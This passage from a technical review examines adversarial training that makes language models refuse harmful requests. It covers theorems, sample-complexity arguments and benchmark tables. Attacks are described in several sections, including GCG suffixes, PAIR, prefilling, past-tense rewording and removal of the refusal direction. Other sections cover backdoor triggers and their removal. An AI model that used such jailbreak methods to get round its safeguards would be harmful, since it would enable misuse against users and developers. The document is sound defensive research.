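A simple argument could turn robustness inside the model into robustness against text. Take the ball of all activations within a distance ε of f(x), and suppose the loss is at most τ everywhere in it. An attacker rewrites the request x as x′. If f(x′) lies in the ball, then g receives an input for which the bound holds. If this is true of every attack in some set of texts, then

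max over the text attacks ≤ max over the ball ≤ τ.

The developer would not have to find or list the text attacks. The argument is valid, but the methods above don't satisfy its premises.

For CAT, the only text in the ball around a request is probably the request itself. A request of 15 tokens has 15 embeddings, and the ball around it contains only sequences of 15 embeddings. A GCG attack that appends 20 tokens produces 35, so it is outside the ball at any radius. An attack that replaces tokens can keep the number of embeddings the same, but the new embeddings are probably too far from the originals. Xhonneux and colleagues set ε to between 5% and 10% of the average length of a token's embedding. Two embeddings of average length that point in unrelated directions are about 141% of that length apart, and they would need a cosine of at least 0.995 to be within 10%.

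The argument is more likely to hold at deeper layers, because differently worded requests with the same meaning might produce similar activations there. But Sheshadri and colleagues chose their radii by trying several values rather than measuring how far jailbreaks move the activations. A larger radius would include more attacks but also more harmless prompts. The results of Yu and colleagues suggest that this conflict is severe, since the activations of successful jailbreaks had moved toward those of harmless prompts. If a jailbreak and a harmless prompt produced identical activations, g would have to treat them alike, and only a change to f could separate them.

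The effective size of a fixed radius can also change during training, because f changes too. If a model doubled the size of its activations and adjusted the later layers to match, its answers would stay the same, but a ball of radius ε would cover only half as large a relative change.

The balls are centered on the training prompts, so a harmful request unlike any of them may be far from every ball. Even polite rewording can get a request past the training. Models trained to refuse "Tell me how to build a bomb" sometimes answered when Xhonneux and colleagues began the request with "Could you please."

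Finally, a 10-step search may miss the worst point in the ball, just as a search over text may miss the worst prompt, so a low training loss doesn't establish the bound τ.

Training against embedding attacks may still protect a model against text prompts. Xhonneux and colleagues found no improvement when they fine-tuned a model with the CAPO loss but without attacks, so the embedding attacks contribute something. They also reported a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, but their p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation comes from only four models. A refusal that survives small changes in every direction may also be less sensitive to many larger ones, but this is a hypothesis about how models generalize and doesn't follow from the minimax problem.

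### A theorem about the length of attacks

Two theorems address how robustness extends beyond the attacks used in training, but for a much simpler task, in-context linear regression. The prompt is a list of examples followed by a question. For example, given the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6) and the question 4, the model should answer 12, because each output is three times the input. The model is a linear transformer with one attention layer and without the usual nonlinear steps. An attacker changes the inputs of the last M examples to make the answer as wrong as possible.

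Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, ask what happens if the attacks in training have length M_train and later attacks have length M_test. Solving the minimax problem exactly is too hard even here, so they minimize a formula that is always at least as large as the true loss. For the resulting model they prove that the robust risk is at most

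O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N² M_test² / M_train⁴),

where d is the number of input coordinates, N is the number of ordinary examples, and O(·) hides constant factors. The last term depends on the lengths only through the ratio √M_test / M_train. If attacks become four times as long, doubling the training length keeps the term the same.

The first term makes the bound weak. In the exact version of the theorem, the bound is always more than 2Tr(Λ), where Tr(Λ) is the total variance of the input coordinates. A model that ignores the prompt and always answers 0 can't be affected by any attack, and its risk is half the average squared correct answer, or Tr(Λ)/2. With ten coordinates of variance 1, that risk is 5, while the bound is above 20. So the theorem does not prove that the trained model is better than one that has learned nothing, though it does give a prediction of how vulnerability changes with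 length.

Fu and colleagues tested the prediction on five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on text, not activations, using GCG suffixes (text added after the request) of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked it with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. Under GCG, the attack success rate rose with √M_test / M_train in every model, where M_test and M_train are the suffix lengths in testing and training, with correlations above 0.7. Training on 20-token suffixes lowered the attack success rate by at least 30%, even for 120-token suffixes.

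The pattern was less regular for other attacks. In some cases, attacks almost never succeeded after training, so there was little variation to correlate. Longer training suffixes gave no consistent benefit against PAIR, which rewrites the whole request.

| Length of suffixes in training | PAIR success, Vicuna-7B | PAIR success, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 84% | 71% |
| 5 tokens | 53% | 20% |
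| 10 tokens | 48% | 17% |
| 20 tokens | 42% | 25% |
| 50 tokens | 55% | 26% |

Some protection therefore does extend to attacks outside the training set, but the theorem describes only the part that concerns length.

### A theorem about the radius

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, add an embedding matrix to the linear transformer. Training attacks the embeddings, with radius ε, and the later attack changes the original inputs of M examples by up to ρ each. This is the very link that CAT relies on. They prove that the robust risk is at most

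O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1).

The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. The fraction shrinks as the radius ε grows, and it is smaller when the singular values are similar. At ε = 1, singular values of 1 and 3 give 82/2 = 41, whereas two singular values of 2 give 32/17, or about 1.9.

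Fu and Wang conclude that training with a larger radius provably improves robustness to attacks on the input, but an upper bound on the risk can fall while the risk itself rises. With one coordinate of variance 1, a singular value of 1 and a very large number of examples, their formula for the trained model's prediction reduces to the correct answer multiplied by 1/(1 + ε²). The table gives the risk without an attack.

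| Training radius ε | Prediction, as a share of the correct answer | Risk without an attack | Fraction in the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.405 | 0.01 |
| Very large | About 0% | 0.5 | About 0 |

The larger radius makes the model less sensitive to its examples, whether or not someone has tampered with them. This helps against a strong attack, because the damage shrinks by the same factor as the prediction. But in the limit of a large radius, the model always predicts 0.

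The O(1) term at the end of the bound does not shrink as the radius grows. In this example, always answering 0 has a risk of 0.5, and the fraction in the bound goes to zero, so the O(1) term must be at least 0.5. The theorem therefore can't show that the risk becomes small, and it can't be used to calculate an attack success rate for a language model.

### Results on text attacks

Sheshadri and colleagues combined ordinary refusal training with attacks on the model's embeddings and deeper layers. The table shows attack success rates for Llama 3 8B. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. AutoPrompt is another method of searching for effective tokens. A many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance.

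| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with internal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

On Llama 2 7B, the combination matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, with over 700 times less computation. Training with untargeted attacks on the activations protected about as well as training with targeted ones against some jailbreaks, but much less well against others. The researchers still got Llama 3 to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail by presenting the question as part of a history lesson. They also warn that in some cases most of the answers their automated judge counted as harmful may have been harmless, so the true rates of harmful answers could be lower.

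Yu and colleagues tested the Llama 3 model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released, using different requests and judges. The PAIR attack succeeded 20.7% of the time, compared with 3.3% in the original evaluation. Its success rate against the model without adversarial training was also much higher than in the original evaluation, at 29.9%, so differences between the tests probably explain most of the discrepancy. It is easier to compare methods within Yu and colleagues' evaluation.

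| Training of Llama 3 8B | GCG | PAIR | Refusal feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% |
| R2D2 | 22.5% | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| CAT | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% |
| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% |

The last column shows results for an attack that removes the feature directly from the activations. The attack succeeded almost half the time against the model trained with latent adversarial training, even though that method trains on changes to activations. Either removing the feature moves the activations outside the balls used in training, or the model is still vulnerable inside them.

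In the ReFAT row, GCG and PAIR both succeeded more often than removing the refusal feature did, so removing that feature is not the worst an attacker can do. Yu and colleagues found that some of the prompts that still worked led the model to answer in Italian or colloquial English, far from the style of the prompts they had used to compute the feature.

Fu and Wang ran a newer comparison on six open models. They made five attack attempts for each of 100 harmful requests and averaged the results. They tested CAT and their own version of it, ER-CAT, which also penalizes the variance of the embedding matrix's singular values.

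| Model | GCG: original | GCG: CAT | GCG: ER-CAT | PAIR: original | PAIR: CAT | PAIR: ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 16.4% | 64.4% | 7.8% | 16.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 7.6% | 56.0% | 12.2% | 16.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 15.6% | 24.2% | 13.4% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 41.8% | 5.0% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 16.8% | 46.2% | 15.2% | 13.6% |
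| Gemma 2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 16.0% | 21.0% | 4.4% | 3.6% |

CAT reduced both success rates in every model. These rates are averages over attempts, so an attacker who needs only one success in five attempts will often do better. But against GCQ, another search for suffixes, CAT raised the attack's success rate on Llama 2 from 5.6% to 8.0%.

The experiment is a weak test of the theorem that inspired ER-CAT. Fu and Wang kept the radius at 0.05 throughout, so they did not check whether a larger radius helps. ER-CAT also gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for CAT. That difference could by itself explain why ER-CAT preserved better answers on Vicuna and Mistral. Changing the strength of the new penalty from 0.2 to 1.0 had no consistent effect.

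All the models in these studies have fewer than 10 billion parameters. The 2026 evaluation of WARDEN, which built on CAT and CAPO, also used open models with 7 or 8 billion. How well the methods work on the largest models is still unknown.

### Hidden triggers

Attacks on activations could also help to remove backdoors, because they don't need the trigger text.

Sheshadri and colleagues tried this on five models that other researchers had trained to become harmful when a prompt contained a secret trigger phrase. Without using the phrases, they fine-tuned the models with DPO to prefer harmless answers, both with and without attacks on layers 4, 12, 20 and 28. A reward model then scored the models' answers to prompts containing the trigger, with higher scores meaning safer answers. On prompts without the trigger, the fine-tuned models typically scored between 3 and 4.

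| Trigger | Before | DPO | DPO with latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 |

With the fifth trigger, CalatheaOrnata, DPO alone made the hidden behavior stronger. When the researchers added rough guesses at the trigger to the training prompts, the score was −12.7 with DPO alone and 2.4 with DPO plus latent attacks.

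This is the most encouraging result for the method, and Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that it solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*. But they knew roughly what the hidden behavior was, and their attacks steered the models toward harmful answers, as the triggers did. A developer who doesn't know whether a trigger causes harmful answers, faulty code or a secret tool call wouldn't know which behavior to steer the attacks toward.

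Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the training mostly weakens unwanted abilities rather than removing them. The researchers trained Zephyr-7B to forget potentially dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking, then retrained it repeatedly on just two relevant examples. On average, the retraining restored 75% of the performance lost through standard forgetting methods, and 60% when latent attacks had been added to those methods.

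### How the training changes refusal

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared the refusal direction in three versions of Llama 2 7B: the standard chat model, one trained with attacks on its embeddings, and one trained with untargeted attacks on its activations at layer 4. They paired 100 harmful prompts with 100 harmless ones, computed the difference in activations for each pair, and used singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the variation in those differences.

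Latent adversarial training concentrated refusal in fewer directions, although the researchers had expected it to spread refusal over many, making it harder to remove. The first two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation, compared with 54% in the standard model and 49% in the model trained on embedding attacks.

The researchers then removed each model's own refusal direction and sent it 520 harmful requests.

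| Version of Llama 2 7B | Requests still refused |
|---|---|
| Standard chat model | 20.4% |
| Trained with attacks on embeddings | 38.1% |
| Trained with attacks on activations | 16.9% |

The standard and latent-trained models differ by only 18 requests, which could be chance. The advantage of training on embeddings is much clearer. Yu and colleagues also found that removing the refusal feature from Llama 3 succeeded less often after CAT than after latent adversarial training, although in their test both trained models resisted the attack better than the original.

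When Abbas and colleagues took the refusal direction from the standard model instead, the latent-trained model resisted its removal somewhat better than the other two. But removing the direction taken from the latent-trained model suppressed refusal most effectively in all three. Latent adversarial training thus seems to have produced a cleaner representation of refusal, which is also a better target for an attacker who can compute it.

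Removing a direction requires access to the model's internals, so this weakness mainly affects models whose weights anyone can download. Abbas and colleagues did not test text jailbreaks. Their result could still matter for models that users can only prompt, because the jailbreaks that Yu and colleagues studied worked largely by suppressing the same kind of direction.

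## How many more training examples does robust refusal need?

Even a perfect search covers only changes to the training prompts, so a developer also has to collect enough prompts for refusal to carry over to new ones. The number of training examples needed to reach a given error is called the sample complexity. Learning theorists have proved that, in simple mathematical models, it can be much higher for robust accuracy than for ordinary accuracy, but nobody has derived how many prompts a real language model would need.

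### Two overlapping classes

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known result. In its model, each input x is a list of d numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input follows a Gaussian distribution with center yμ and standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The learner doesn't know μ, a list of d numbers whose Euclidean length is √d, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1. After training, an opponent may change every coordinate of a new input by up to ε.

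For example, suppose d is 10,000, σ is 6.5 and every coordinate of μ is +1 or −1. The learner sees one example and uses w = yx as its weights. To classify a new input, it multiplies each coordinate by its weight, adds the products and predicts the sign of the total. Each weight is mostly noise, but over 10,000 coordinates the signal adds up while the noise largely cancels. For an input from the +1 class, the total averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 4,300, so it has the wrong sign about 1% of the time.

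The opponent lowers this total by moving each coordinate in the direction opposite to its weight's sign. The weights have an average size of about 5.2, so with ε = 0.25 the total falls by about 0.25 × 5.2 × 10,000 = 13,000. This usually makes it negative, and the robust error is about 77%. A learner who knew μ would use weights of size 1, and the same attack would lower the total by only 2,500. So a nearly perfect robust classifier exists, but one example is not enough to find it.

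Averaging yx over several examples reduces the noise in the weights, which gives the opponent less to exploit. With six examples, the attack lowers the total by about 5,700, and the robust error drops to just under 1%.

In general, Schmidt and colleagues proved that on the order of ε²√d examples are enough for a robust error of 1%, if σ is at most a certain constant times d^(1/4) and ε is between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4. They also proved that no algorithm can do much better. If σ equals a constant times d^(1/4) and the number of examples is at most

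c ε²√d / log d,

where c is another constant, every algorithm has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is practically the same as guessing.

For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.25, ε²√d is 6.25, but the main theorems give the number of examples only up to unspecified constants. With the constants from the paper's appendix, the upper bound is 64 × 6.25 = 400 examples and the lower bound is less than one, so the theorems do not prove a gap at this size. The table below extends the example to more values of d, with ε = 0.25 and σ = 0.65 × d^(1/4). The last column uses the appendix's lower bound, which is an average over random choices of μ.

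| Dimensions d | Examples for 1% ordinary error | Examples for 1% robust error, by averaging | Most examples at which every algorithm provably does no better than guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 6 | None |
| 1 million | 1 | 28 | None |
| 100 million | 1 | About 200 | 1 |
| 10 billion | 1 | About 1,800 | 14 |

### Why no algorithm can avoid the gap

The proof of the lower bound resembles Huber's argument about contaminated data, in that the opponent makes two different cases look the same. Draw μ at random from a standard Gaussian. After n examples, the best estimate of μ is

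m = n/(σ² + n) × the average of yx.

Given the data, a new input from the +1 class follows a Gaussian centered at m, and one from the −1 class follows a Gaussian with the same spread centered at −m. The opponent subtracts m from the +1 inputs and adds it to the −1 inputs. Both classes then have the same distribution, centered at 0, so any classifier is wrong half the time on average.

The opponent can do this only if no coordinate of m is larger than ε. After one example in our 10,000-dimensional case, a typical coordinate of m is about 0.15, which is within the limit of 0.25. But the largest of 10,000 Gaussian coordinates is about four times the typical size, or 0.6, so the attack isn't allowed. The lower bound contains a logarithm because of this requirement on the largest coordinate.

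The opponent needs the training data but not the classifier, because the same change works against every algorithm. More computing power or a better training method would not help the learner.

Schmidt and colleagues saw a similar gap in real images. They adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, until it classified essentially all the training images correctly under attack. On new images it was about 87% accurate without an attack and 47% with one.

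### A different model can remove the gap

The gap also depends on the data and on the kind of classifier. In the same paper's Bernoulli model, each coordinate of an input is +1 or −1 and matches the corresponding coordinate of yμ with probability 1/2 + τ. If d is 10,000 and τ is 0.1, each coordinate matches 60% of the time, and one example is again enough for high ordinary accuracy.

A linear classifier is easy to attack here. Even with μ as the weights, the total averages 2,000, and an opponent can lower it by 5,000 by changing every coordinate by 0.5. Schmidt and colleagues proved that once ε exceeds 3τ, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 1/6, no matter how much data it is trained on.

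The solution is to round each coordinate to +1 or −1 before classifying. A change smaller than 1 can't flip a coordinate's sign, so rounding restores the original input exactly, and one example is enough for robust accuracy too. When the researchers added a similar step to networks that classify handwritten digits, the networks needed far fewer examples to become robust. The same step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where pixels take many values between black and white.

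A rough equivalent for prompts would be a program that decodes Base64 before the request reaches the model. This would completely undo one way of disguising a request, but nobody has a program that reduces every possible rewording to a plain request.

### Examples without labels

Most of the additional examples do not need labels, as Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) showed in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They analyzed self-training in the Gaussian model. The learner trains a first classifier on the labeled examples, uses it to guess labels for a larger unlabeled set, and trains the final classifier on that set with the guessed labels.

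Suppose n₀ labeled examples are enough to reach a modest ordinary accuracy. When d is large enough, 4ε²√(d n₀) labeled examples give a robust error of at most 0.1%. Self-training reaches the same error with n₀ labeled examples and 288ε²√(d n₀) unlabeled ones. It needs far fewer labels, but uses 72 unlabeled examples for every labeled example that training on labeled data alone would need.

Self-training still works when many of the guessed labels are wrong. If 10% are wrong, they cancel out another 10% that are correct, so the average still points toward μ with about 80% of its original strength. The noise in the average shrinks as the learner adds examples.

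On CIFAR-10, adding 500,000 unlabeled images produced a robust accuracy of 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for a leading method without them. In a test on photographs of house numbers, replacing the guessed labels with the true ones added at most one percentage point.

However, if only a share α of the unlabeled inputs belongs to the task, the number of relevant inputs needed grows by a factor of 1/α. When α is 10%, the learner needs ten times as many relevant inputs, and so a hundred times as many inputs in total.

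Developers of language models have plenty of unlabeled prompts, for example from users' conversations. But a model that mistakes harmful requests in a certain disguise for harmless ones will label them wrongly, and training it on more of them with those labels will only reinforce the mistake.

### When no amount of data is enough

The Gaussian result covers one family of distributions. Researchers have also looked for guarantees that hold for every distribution. These depend on how flexible the class of classifiers is, which is usually measured by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

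Suppose a filter gives each prompt a danger score and refuses everything above a cutoff. For any single prompt, one cutoff refuses it and another lets it through. But for two prompts with different scores, no cutoff refuses the lower-scoring one and lets the higher-scoring one through. The class of filters obtained by varying the cutoff therefore has VC dimension 1. In ordinary learning, a finite VC dimension guarantees that, given enough data, the classifier with the fewest training errors will do nearly as well as the best classifier in the class.

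Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that this guarantee can fail when there is an opponent. A rough version of their construction, with invented numbers, has 3,000 harmful requests, each with its own set of rewritings. Each classifier in the class refuses everything except one rewriting of each of 1,000 of the requests, and no two classifiers fail on the same rewriting. The VC dimension is at most 1, because for any two rewritings, either no classifier fails on both or no classifier fails on only one.

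Attackers will use only 2,000 of the requests, and one classifier in the class is safe on all of these. The learner sees 1,000 of them and picks a classifier that is safe on those 1,000. That classifier's 1,000 failures are all among the 2,000 requests the learner hasn't seen. Attackers will use half of these unseen requests, but the learner can't tell which half, so on average 500 of the failures are on requests attackers will use. The average robust risk is then 500/2,000, or 25%, even though the class contains a classifier with zero robust risk.

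More data would solve this particular case, but Montasser and colleagues combined such cases into a single class, still with a VC dimension of 1, on which every proper learning rule can fail at any sample size. A proper rule always chooses a classifier from the class. For any such rule and any number of examples, some distribution gives a robust risk above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Adversarial training is a proper rule because it looks for the network of a given design with the lowest robust training error.

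An improper rule can output a classifier outside the class. In our example, a majority vote among any three classifiers is always safe because no rewriting makes more than one of them fail. Montasser and colleagues proved that a similar improper rule works for every class with a finite VC dimension and every uncertainty set. Their rule trains many classifiers on small subsets of the data, concentrating on the rewritings that earlier classifiers got wrong, and combines them by majority vote.

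The rule can need many training examples. If the class contains a perfectly robust classifier, the rule needs on the order of VV*/r examples to reach a robust risk of r, ignoring logarithmic factors. V is the VC dimension, and V* is a related quantity that can be almost as large as 2^(V+1). For V = 10, V* could be about 2,000. For linear classifiers, V* is only proportional to V.

If each request has k rewritings, a version of the rule needs a number of examples that grows only slightly faster than log k. With suffixes of 20 tokens, k is roughly 10^94 and its natural logarithm is about 216. However, the rule also needs classifiers with no robust error on the small subsets, and checking this means solving the inner maximization exactly, so the rule reduces the data needed but doesn't make the search easier.

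Montasser's doctoral thesis, *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), extended this work with a general characterization of which classes are robustly learnable and a minimax optimal learner.

### Refusal and natural rewordings

These theorems show that robust learning can need far more data than ordinary learning, but they don't show that robust refusal does. Nobody knows what d and σ would be for refusal, and rewording a request is different from changing every coordinate of an input by up to ε. Language models also start with extensive knowledge from pretraining, and Schmidt and colleagues note that a learner with prior information could need fewer examples than their lower bound requires. Researchers have to test whether refusal carries over to new wordings.

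Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) found in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* that refusal training often didn't generalize to harmful requests rephrased in the past tense. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn 100 harmful requests into questions about the past, such as "How did people make a Molotov cocktail?" They allowed 20 attempts per request and counted the attack as successful if any answer was harmful. The table shows their results with GPT-4 as the judge.

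| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

The 20 attempts explain only part of the increase, since a single past-tense attempt succeeded on 57% of requests to GPT-4o. With a stricter judge, Llama 3 70B, GPT-4o's rate after 20 attempts was 65%. R2D2 was the most vulnerable model, even though it was trained against GCG's suffixes. These models date from 2024, so newer ones may have learned to handle this rewording.

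The results also suggest that a majority vote would help less than in the theorem. The attack broke GPT-4o on 88 of the 100 requests and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 74, so it broke both on at least 62, though not necessarily with the same wording. Separately trained models can share weaknesses because they learn from similar data.

Relatively few examples can be enough to teach a model to refuse requests reworded in a way the developer already knows about. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50 requests. They kept the 394 examples fixed and varied the number of ordinary conversations mixed in.

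| Share of refusals in the training data | Past-tense attack success |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% |
| 2% | 24% |
| 5% | 0% |
| 10% | 2% |
| 30% | 0% |

The model had learned to refuse past-tense questions about requests it had not trained on, although it also refused harmless ones more often. With the same 394 examples, the attack success rate was 24% or near zero depending on the rest of the data, so the number of examples needed for robust refusal is not fixed, even for a single rewording.

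### Generating the missing prompts

Hu and colleagues, who blame such failures on poor coverage of natural prompts, proposed distributional adversarial training (DAT) as a remedy. Their argument separates two sources of error. Let R_found be the average loss that the search finds on the training prompts, R_train the true average worst loss on those prompts, and R_pop the same average over all the prompts that matter. Then

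R_pop = R_found + (R_train − R_found) + (R_pop − R_train).

The first bracket is the error from a weak search, and the second is the error from poor coverage. If the three losses were 0.02, 0.05 and 0.40, a perfect search would find only 0.03 more loss, while poor coverage would account for 0.35.

DAT tries to reduce the second bracket by generating new prompts with a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. Most language models write only from left to right. The researchers gave the diffusion model the beginning of a harmful answer and had it fill in a prompt that could have led to that answer. They generated 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviors and kept the 16 per behavior that worked best against the model they were training. They then trained that model on these 1,600 prompts with CAT, the method that attacks embeddings.

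Their theorem compares R_pop with R_diff, the average worst loss over prompts from the generator. Assume that the loss always lies between −M and M. Assume also that, for a given harmful answer, the total variation distance between the true distribution of prompts and the generator's distribution is at most ε on average. Then

|R_pop − R_diff| ≤ 2Mε.

The proof starts by turning one distribution into the other, which requires moving only a share ε of the probability. This changes the average loss by at most 2Mε, when the whole share moves from prompts with a loss of −M to prompts with a loss of M. Averaging over harmful answers gives the theorem.

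With M = 1 and ε = 0.1, the gap is at most 0.2, so a loss of 0.05 on generated prompts would guarantee a loss of at most 0.25 on natural ones. If the loss is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the same argument gives a gap of at most 0.1. But the generator could still completely miss a style of rewording that makes up 10% of the true distribution.

The theorem says little about the trained models, for several reasons:

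- Nobody has measured ε. The theorem assumes that the generator is faithful, and there is no complete list of natural prompts to compare it with.
- The loss used in training involves logarithms of probabilities, which have no fixed limit. The researchers point out that clipping the loss would make it bounded, but they removed the loss thresholds from CAT because this improved robustness. If M were 100, the bound for ε = 0.1 would be 20.
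- Selecting the best 16 of 1,000 prompts changes their distribution. Keeping only the top 1.6% of a distribution puts it at a total variation distance of 0.984 from the original, so the training prompts are far from the generator's distribution even if the generator is perfect.
- The attack on the embeddings has no effective limit. The researchers describe its radius as infinite and set it to 10 million in practice, so only the number of search steps restrains it. Training therefore guarantees nothing about any defined ball around a prompt. With an infinite radius, the attack could turn any prompt into any other sequence of embeddings of the same length. The true worst loss would then depend only on the prompt's length and the harmful answer, and better coverage of wordings would make no difference to it.

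Choosing which prompts to train on still helped in practice. In a comparison adjusted for how often the models answered harmless requests, training on the 16 best prompts per behavior stopped 78% of attacks with generated prompts, compared with 39% for the 16 worst.

### How much coverage helps

Hu and colleagues tested their models on 100 harmful requests. The inpainting attack in the table uses prompts from the diffusion model. Best-of-N tries 1,000 random changes, such as scrambled words and odd capitals. The last column gives the share of requests for which at least one attack worked, counting 1,000 repetitions of the plain request as an attack.

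| Llama 3 8B | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Generated prompts, no embedding attack | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

On Qwen2.5-14B, at least one attack worked on 93% of requests when the model was trained with CAT, 75% with MixAT and 18% with DAT. Generated prompts alone are not enough, because the model in the fifth row remains vulnerable to Best-of-N. Good coverage protects against different attacks than a strong search does.

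DAT's advantage comes almost entirely from the inpainting attack, which generates prompts the same way DAT's training data was generated, though for different requests. The other attacks together succeeded on between 13% and 17% of requests with CAT, between 4% and 10% with MixAT, and between 8% and 18% with DAT. The researchers also did not test past-tense or translated requests, although failures on such requests motivated their work.

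As the number of generated prompts per behavior rose from 1 to 16, the success rate of the inpainting attack fell from 54% to 22%, which works out to a reduction of about a fifth per doubling. If the trend continued, reaching 1% would take roughly 220,000 prompts per behavior. That is a long extrapolation from a single model and attack, and it shouldn't be read as an estimate for other kinds of rewording.

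The variety of training examples can matter as well as their number. *CHASE* (2026) compares two versions of the same defense, one trained on prompts from PAIR and the other on more varied prompts from an attacker that learned to rewrite requests through reinforcement learning. The version trained on PAIR's prompts worked well against PAIR but poorly against attacks that work differently. It reduced attack success by an average of 28.6%, compared with 43.2% for the other version.

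### A retest, and the answers that training leaves out

Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, retested the DAT models that Hu and colleagues had released.

| Attack on DAT | Llama 3 8B, original test | Llama 3 8B, retest | Qwen2.5-14B, original test | Qwen2.5-14B, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8% | 38% | 0% | 35% |
| Inpainting | 32% | 15% | 14% | 11% |
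| Any attack | 36% | 47% | 18% | 44% |

The retest used a stronger version of PAIR, which also broke the original Llama model on 70% of requests, up from 30%. Latent adversarial training did much worse than DAT in the retest too, with at least one attack working on 96% of requests to Llama.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues argue that training has to cover the model's possible answers as well as its prompts. DAT teaches the model a fixed refusal and makes one particular harmful answer less likely. It does not directly train the model on what to do if it starts to comply in some other way. When they sampled 100,000 answers from the Qwen model trained with DAT, more than 99% were the same sentence. When they forced it to begin with eight tokens of a harmful answer, it no longer refused directly, and mostly stopped or produced broken text.

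Their method lets the attacked model generate its own answer. At every token, a frozen copy that is given the plain request, sometimes with an instruction to refuse, supplies the target probabilities. One prompt can therefore teach the model to recover from many openings. Let K be the KL divergence between the two copies' distributions over the rest of the answer. They proved that the two copies' probabilities of eventually refusing differ by at most √(K/2). If K is 0.02 and the frozen copy eventually refuses 95% of the time, the attacked model eventually refuses at least 85% of the time.

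But K is a sum over tokens, so an average divergence of only 0.01 per token adds up to 2 over 200 tokens. The bound on the difference is then 1, which guarantees nothing. The actual training loss is also an approximation that averages over tokens and uses only the answers judged harmful.

The method reduced the share of requests that any attack could break to 8% on Llama and 14% on Qwen, but left both models prone to refusing harmless requests. It started from the same 100 harmful behaviors as DAT, so the improvement didn't require a longer list. However, it needed many more attacks, with about 228,000 attempts in each of Llama's seven training rounds. Training and the final test used the same kinds of attack, so the results don't show how well the models would refuse harmful requests reworded in a way that neither included.

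## Must robust refusal make a model less helpful?

A model that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer. If the loss counts only harmful answers, this model has zero robust risk for any uncertainty set and solves the minimax problem exactly. Such a model is useless, so training also has to reward helpfulness. The guarantee from a low loss then depends on the weight of that reward.

Let A be the worst-case rate of answering harmful requests and B the rate of refusing harmless ones, and suppose training minimizes A + wB. Refusing everything gives A = 0 and B = 1, for a total of w. If w is 0.01, a total of 0.01 guarantees that A is at most 1%, but the model may still refuse every harmless request. If w is 1, the same total guarantees that both rates are at most 1%, though there may be no model that achieves this total.

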